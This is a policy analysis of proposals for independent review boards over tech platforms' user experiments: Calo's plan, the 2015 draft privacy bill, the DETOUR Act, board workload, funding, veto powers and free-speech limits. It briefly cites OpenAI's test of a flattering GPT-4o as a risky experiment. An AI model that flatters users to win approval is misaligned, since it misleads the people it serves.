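Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the earliest proposal in *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013). He began from the point that companies know far more about their customers than customers know about them, and also design the websites and stores where the two meet. A marketer could use this advantage to find out when a dieter's willpower runs low and advertise junk food at that moment.

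Under Calo's plan, the FTC, the Commerce Department or industry itself would commission a report, modeled on the Belmont Report, on the ethics of consumer research. Each company that studies consumers at scale would then set up a small committee of employees with varied training, such as law and engineering, who would follow rules written in advance. The committee would fast-track projects that clearly aim to benefit consumers and look harder at others, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund.

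Calo did not want to put companies under academic review, because they have to move fast, protect trade secrets and satisfy investors. He hoped a good committee would spare them scandals and perhaps earn them a safe harbor, in which the FTC would not act against a company whose process was robust and open enough. Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy* quotes him as saying that Facebook would have fared better in 2014 with established criteria and a record of why it approved its emotion study.

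Calo called his plan a thought experiment and expected companies to try to game it. Its fast track would be easiest to game. In her chapter for Selinger and colleagues, Michelle Meyer points out that time spent on Facebook brings in advertising money but is also a reasonable, if imperfect, sign that people enjoy the site. A product team could therefore present almost any engagement test as good for users, and a committee of colleagues would find it hard to disagree.

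Two years later, the idea reached a draft bill, the White House's *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* (2015). The bill would have required companies that used personal data in a way that was unreasonable in its context to give people special notice and a way to limit the risk. A company could skip both if an FTC-approved Privacy Review Board supervised the analysis. The board had to find that notice and choice were impractical, that the analysis would probably bring substantial benefits to others besides the company, that the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the privacy risks, and that the likely benefits outweighed those risks.

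Few A/B tests would have reached such a board. One factor in judging the context was whether people could foresee the company using their data to improve its product, and most product tests fit that description fairly well. Even for an unusual test, a company could notify people instead of seeking the board's review, which offered a way out of that duty. The board would have reviewed the analysis of data more than the treatment of users.

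Critics attacked the draft Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act from both sides. Julie Brill, then an FTC commissioner, said it had "serious weaknesses" in protecting consumers, according to National Law Review's *FTC Commissioner Comments on Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights* (2015). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected to safe harbors for companies that adopted codes of conduct, because it thought the process for writing such codes had already failed. Industry groups complained of red tape. The law firm Wiley predicted that the bill would struggle to pass in *President's Controversial Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act Informs Federal Privacy Dialogue*, and Congress never passed it.

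### A choice of inside or outside boards

*Beyond the Common Rule* (Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome, 2015) gives the most detailed design. All three were at the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. The proposed board would review experiments, uses of data outside the setting where the company collected it, and analyses that might treat some groups worse than others.

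A company could choose between an outside board and an internal one. An outside board could serve many companies under a regulator's supervision, and its approval would create a presumption that the project was legitimate if anyone later challenged it. An internal board's approval would count only as evidence of legitimacy. Polonetsky and colleagues compare the choice to an old argument about corporate directors. Outside directors are more independent but know less about the business, and they are often less independent than they look because management nominates them and the company pays them.

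One proposal for strengthening internal boards would make the company's privacy officer the chair and have the company promise to dismiss that officer only for cause. Securities regulators could require listed companies to disclose the reasons for any such dismissal. The board would have its own budget, record the reasons for its decisions, and be able to approve a project conditionally and review it again once data came in. But it would also include marketing and public relations staff, whose jobs may depend on the projects under review.

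Rewarding companies for independent review is an attractive alternative to requiring it, but a presumption of legitimacy would be a small reward. The FTC has taken no public action against a user experiment, so companies face little risk of the challenge that the presumption would protect them from.

Tene and Polonetsky's *Beyond IRBs* noted that the Belmont Report was written for controlled experiments on a limited number of people who deal directly with researchers. Platforms' tests are very different. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel accepts the need for new thinking but not for self-regulation. His 2017 paper, which has the same short title, argues that self-regulation rarely protects the weaker party when power is very unequal, and that its failure in the 1950s and 1960s led to the Belmont Report and the Common Rule.

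James Grimmelmann would use the existing IRB system rather than build a new institution, because he thinks Maryland's statute already extends the federal rules to companies. He and Leslie Meltzer Henry asked the FTC to make Facebook accept a review group whose refusals management could not overrule, a stricter arrangement than anything Calo or Polonetsky's team proposed. IRBs already have trained members and a procedure for waiving consent, but the federal definition of research excludes a test, even a harmful one, if the company wants only to improve its own product.

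Schroeder would apply the same minimum standards to everyone who studies people: some outside oversight, a specific and legitimate purpose, and as much informed consent as possible. Each organization could then adapt the details to its own work.

### The DETOUR Act

The Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act is the proposal that went furthest toward a compulsory board. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced versions in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to The Record's *Senators take another shot at cracking down on 'dark patterns'*. Most of the bill is about dark patterns, which are designs that trick people into choices such as giving up their data. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a co-sponsor, said in a 2021 release from Warner's office that it would also prohibit behavioral experiments on users without their informed consent.

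The latest text, the U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), applies to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in a 30-day period. Its definition of an online service is broad enough to include a large chatbot. Its research provisions cover behavioral or psychological experiments whose interventions are designed to "alter or manipulate the emotions of users".

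For those experiments, a company would need each person's consent before putting them in a group, and acceptance of its general terms would not count. Unlike an IRB, the board would have no power to waive consent. Consent from anyone under 17 would not count, and the bill does not mention parental permission, so it would effectively ban these experiments on younger teenagers, including a trial of whether a calmer feed improves their mood.

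People could also withdraw later. If a company found that it had no valid consent from some users and could not get it within two business days, it would have to delete their data from the experiment, or stop the experiment if it could not delete the data. Every 90 days, companies would have to tell participants the general purpose of the research and tell the public about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. The FTC would enforce these requirements as it enforces its own rules against unfair and deceptive practices.

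The company would also have to set up an "independent review board" that could approve such experiments, require changes or refuse them. It would have to register the board with the FTC and disclose the members' names, résumés, pay and conflicts of interest, the board's reporting line to management, and the veto procedure. The FTC would have two years to write standards that protect boards from improper influence.

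It is unclear how independent this board would be. Colin Gray, a design researcher at Purdue University, praised the bill for creating independent oversight, according to Augusta Free Press' *Lawmakers announce support for bill to ban manipulative dark patterns*. But the sponsors' release, from Senator Mark Warner's office (2023), describes the board as internal. The bill lets the company choose the members and does not require any outside members. Unless the FTC's standards added requirements, a DETOUR board could be less independent than a university IRB, which must have at least one outside member.

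The 2023 bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and expired when that Congress ended. The *DETOUR Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI-related laws, lists it as defunct, and nobody appears to have reintroduced it in the current Congress, which ends in January 2027.

Lawmakers have since turned to other questions. A child-safety bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require a study of chatbots and minors' mental health, and reports on social media use and safety tools. In June, Senator Richard Blumenthal called a revised House version of the Kids Online Safety Act "dead in the Senate," according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026). CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Warner's latest proposal would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents and require them to act in their users'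 interests. No bill from 2025 or 2026 seems to provide for advance review of user experiments.

### Which tests should go to the board

DETOUR's sponsors clearly had the Facebook emotion study in mind, but their definition fits the other known cases poorly because it depends on the experimenter's intent. TikTok designed its holdout to measure a safeguard and its effect on use, not to make anyone sad, so the company could argue that the bill did not apply.

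The alternative is a list of features that make a test risky whatever its purpose. A sensible list would cover tests that withhold an existing protection, deliberately make a service worse, give users false information, or are likely to affect mood, health or jobs. It would also cover tests that an expert on the company's staff has raised doubts about. The table applies both approaches to experiments from earlier sections.

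| Experiment | DETOUR definition | List of risky features |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's emotion study | Covered | Covered: mood |
| OkCupid's false match scores | Doubtful, and the site was probably too small | Covered: false information |
| Bing's less relevant results | Not covered | Covered: a service made worse on purpose |
| LinkedIn's suggestions of weak ties | Not covered | Covered: jobs |
| TikTok's holdout | Probably not covered | Covered: a protection withheld |
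| OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o | Probably not covered | Covered, because expert testers had doubts |

The list does better partly because it draws on these cases, and it will probably miss some future ones, so someone has to check the tests that a company does not submit. In 2011, the federal government suggested a similar check for low-risk academic studies. Researchers would register these studies without waiting for a review board, and auditors would check a small sample. The National Academies supported the idea, but the 2017 revision of the Common Rule did not adopt it.

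A random audit is better at detecting widespread evasion than rare mistakes. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a year and submits 100 to the board. If 2 percent of the other 9,900 should have been submitted, a random audit of 100 of them has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that should have been. If the share is half a percent, the chance falls to 39 percent, and the auditor would need to check about 500 tests to raise it above 90 percent. Auditing 500 tests is manageable if the company has kept a short written plan for each.

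### How much a board could review

Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016. If a platform ran 10,000 a year and sent 1 percent to full review, the board would see 100 a year, or about two a week. At 5 percent, it would see 500 a year, or about ten a week.

Suppose, for illustration, that the board has five members and each spends two hours reading a proposal and half an hour discussing it. The table shows the workload for a company that runs 10,000 tests a year and for one that runs 100,000, about as many as Microsoft runs.

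| Tests a year | Share in full review | Reviews a week | Hours a week for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 10 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 20 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 100 | 250 |

Professors could handle the first case in their spare time, but the second would need members whose main job is the board. In the last case, the company would need about 36 full-time reviewers, enough for seven panels of five. That is a real expense, but not an absurd one for a company that can run 100,000 experiments.

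Sorting 10,000 proposed tests a year would take a trained screener about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each, roughly one full-time job. The screener matters more than any single board member, because a test the screener clears never reaches the board. At Facebook, research leads inside the company did this job. An independent board should employ the screener, or at least audit the screener's decisions.

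Caseload also affects the quality of review. Polonetsky and colleagues worried that requests from many companies would overwhelm a small number of outside boards. A board that had to decide a hundred cases a week would probably start approving them by habit. Sending a board a well-chosen 1 percent of tests is better than sending it 5 percent when it doesn't have time to read them.

### Who appoints the members and who pays them

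Any board needs money, and the platform is the obvious source. Critics reasonably expect a board that depends on a company's payments to come to approve what the company wants. Commercial IRBs face the same suspicion, although the Government Accountability Office did not find that they make worse decisions than other IRBs.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that payment arrangements matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had a second team recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. A smoke reading is easier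 to recheck than a judgment about whether a risk is reasonable, so the same changes might do less for a review board. Still, the result suggests that it is possible to charge the regulated companies without letting them choose their reviewers.

Each large platform could pay a fee based on its number of users into a common fund for the review board, and a regulator or an independent trust could appoint the members for fixed terms. Research proposals would be assigned to panels at random so that no company could seek out a lenient one. This design only works if several companies take part. A company acting alone could copy Facebook's arrangement for its Oversight Board, which rules on the company's decisions about individual posts. In 2019 Facebook put $130 million into a trust for that board and gave up the right to take the money back. But Facebook helped choose the members, and a board that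 uses up its money has to ask the company for more.

Outside members would need to learn how a platform works, which the academics in the 2020 election project found difficult. The company's engineers could explain each proposal and then leave before the vote. Former employees of other platforms would also make useful members. Users should have seats too, including parents and perhaps older teenagers, because they know better than lawyers what people expect of a feed.

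### Blocking a test or only advising

Unlike an IRB, which can reject a study, the auditor in Meta's settlement can only make recommendations. Meyer's main objection to strict review is that a company may respond by releasing a change to everyone without testing it, a risk that people tend to overlook because nobody calls a release an experiment. She has used the term "A/B illusion" for the habit of judging a test of a change more harshly than its untested release.

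A rough calculation with invented figures shows how serious the objection is that review could push platforms to skip testing. Suppose a platform with 100 million users tests each planned change on 1 percent of them for two weeks, which is long enough to notice any harm and stop. Each harmful test results in 2 million user-weeks of exposure. If the company instead releases a harmful change without testing it and needs four weeks to notice the problem, the exposure is 400 million user-weeks, 200 times as much. Even a board that stopped every harmful test would therefore do more harm than good if it led the company to release more than one in 200 harmful changes untested.

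The calculation assumes that the test would have caught the harm. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o did not, because it measured whether people liked the answers. The calculation also assumes that teams would rather release a change untested than submit the test for review. Teams run tests largely to find out whether a change makes money, so a short review might not deter many of them, though a slow one easily could.

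The objection also applies only to some tests. If a board refuses to let a company try a new feature on a few people, the company will often release it untested, but if the board refuses a test that withholds a safeguard most users already have, everybody gets the safeguard. If a board had refused TikTok's holdout, the other 15 million people would have received the protection. Refusing a test of a fake safety button or deliberately bad search results likewise leaves users with a working button or normal results. The company would lose information, sometimes including valuable evidence about whether a safeguard works, but the refusal would put nobody at greater risk unless the safeguard itself did harm.

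The board should probably have different powers over different tests. It could have a veto over tests that withhold protections, deceive users or make a service worse on purpose. For tests of new features, it could advise, set conditions such as a smaller group or an earlier stop, and publish its advice if the company ignores it. A veto over new features would make sense only if it covered the release as well as the test. That would make the board a product regulator, a role that none of these proposals includes.

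### Secrets, deadlines and appeals

Trade secrets are a weaker obstacle than companies suggest, since a reviewer seldom needs the code. Publication is harder, because announcing a test of a new feature reveals a platform's plans to competitors. The board could delay publication until the test has ended and the feature has been launched or dropped, for perhaps a year at most. It could then publish each test's purpose, length and number of participants, along with the board's decision and reasons. It should also publish how many proposals it refused. DETOUR's public disclosures would cover only experiments meant to increase engagement or sales, and would not include the board's decisions.

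Neither Calo's essay nor the DETOUR bill sets a deadline for decisions. A board needs one, because many tests last only a week or two. Five working days would be reasonable for a full review and one day for the screener. The rules also need to cover missed deadlines. The EU's AI Act generally treats a regulator's silence as approval after 30 days. That is sensible for a new feature, where delay may harm users, but the board's silence should count as refusal when the company wants to withhold a protection. An emergency safety change that goes to everyone should not need board review.

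Conditional approval, as Polonetsky's team suggests, would help keep reviews short. A board that is unsure about a test could let it begin with 10,000 people and ask to see the first week's results before the test expands.

The White House draft allowed appeals to a federal court against the FTC's decision to approve or reject a board, but not against a board's decision on a project. A platform board could allow one appeal to a second panel, as long as that panel sees the first decision. Otherwise, platforms could use appeals to shop for a lenient reviewer. In 2002 the FDA considered requiring researchers to tell an IRB about earlier reviews of the same study, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that shopping was not a widespread problem. Shopping may be more common among platforms, which would have far more proposals and stronger reasons to try again.

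None of the proposals lets users appeal. Users who don't know about a test can't object to it. But a board could accept complaints from employees and from people who notice something odd, and reopen its review of a study that is still running.

### What is known about IRBs

All these designs borrow from the IRB, so it matters whether IRBs work. In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed research on IRBs since 1975. According to the National Academies, they found no study of whether boards protect the people in research. They found that boards interpreted the same regulations differently, took different amounts of time and reached different decisions. Another review that year, by Silberman and Kahn, covered 52 studies of the time and money that IRB review takes. It found long and variable waits, often for the same protocol at different institutions.

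Later work has mostly measured the review process. By 2013 an accreditation body was collecting figures from 183 member organizations on review times, staff and reported breaches of the rules, and another network had compared 100 boards. Charles Lidz and colleagues, who recorded meetings at ten academic medical centers, reported in 2012 that board members often did not discuss every criterion in the regulations. A 2015 literature survey led by Stuart Nicholls found 198 empirical articles on ethics review but no controlled trial of a review procedure.

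Review boards may work despite the lack of evidence, since the harmful studies they prevent are hard to count and they may also deter bad proposals. Inconsistent decisions are not always wrong, since two careful people can disagree about a risk. But IRBs have known drawbacks and unmeasured benefits, which is a good reason to start a platform IRB with the few kinds of test where the case for review is strongest.

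A platform board could measure its own consistency with little extra work by sending some proposals to two panels, without telling either about the other. If each panel refused 10 of the same 100 proposals at random, they would still agree on about 82 decisions but would refuse only about one proposal in common. The number of shared refusals is therefore a much better test than the overall rate of agreement. If the panels shared only about one refusal, companies would be right to say that the board was refusing proposals almost at random.

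### Free speech

In the United States, a compulsory board would also face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards. A law requiring platforms to get a board's approval before trying a new ranking would look like a licensing requirement for speech, which American courts rarely accept. The law professor Philip Hamburger has made a similar argument against university IRBs since 2004.

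Duties to report may be vulnerable in court too. In August 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that companies assess and report the risk that their services expose children to harmful material. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine surveyed 19 federal online safety bills in *Federal Online Safety Legislation Hits Congress* (2026) and described the proposals as constitutionally fraught.

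DETOUR's definition seems especially open to challenge. An editor who puts a moving story at the top of a page also means to alter readers' emotions, and a platform could argue that its ranking does the same. The sponsors would answer that the bill regulates experiments on people, not the content of posts, and that a company could still publish what it likes to everyone. That answer is reasonable but may not prevail, because the bill would still restrict rankings based on their intended emotional effect.

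A narrower law would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment gives little protection to false statements about a product, so a ban on fake safety controls should be fairly safe. The Court in *Moody* also expressly left open how it would treat feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and many of the systems that platforms test work this way. A company required to disclose how many people were in a control group, and for how long, would be stating facts about its conduct rather than an opinion about speech.

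Voluntary arrangements avoid most of the problem. Calo's safe harbor and the presumption of legitimacy that Polonetsky and colleagues propose both offer a benefit to companies that accept review, without forcing anyone to ask permission. A company can also agree in a settlement to restrictions that Congress might not be able to impose, as Meta did when it accepted an auditor. In their next case against a platform, the states could ask for a board with a veto over holdouts, and a company facing trial might well agree.
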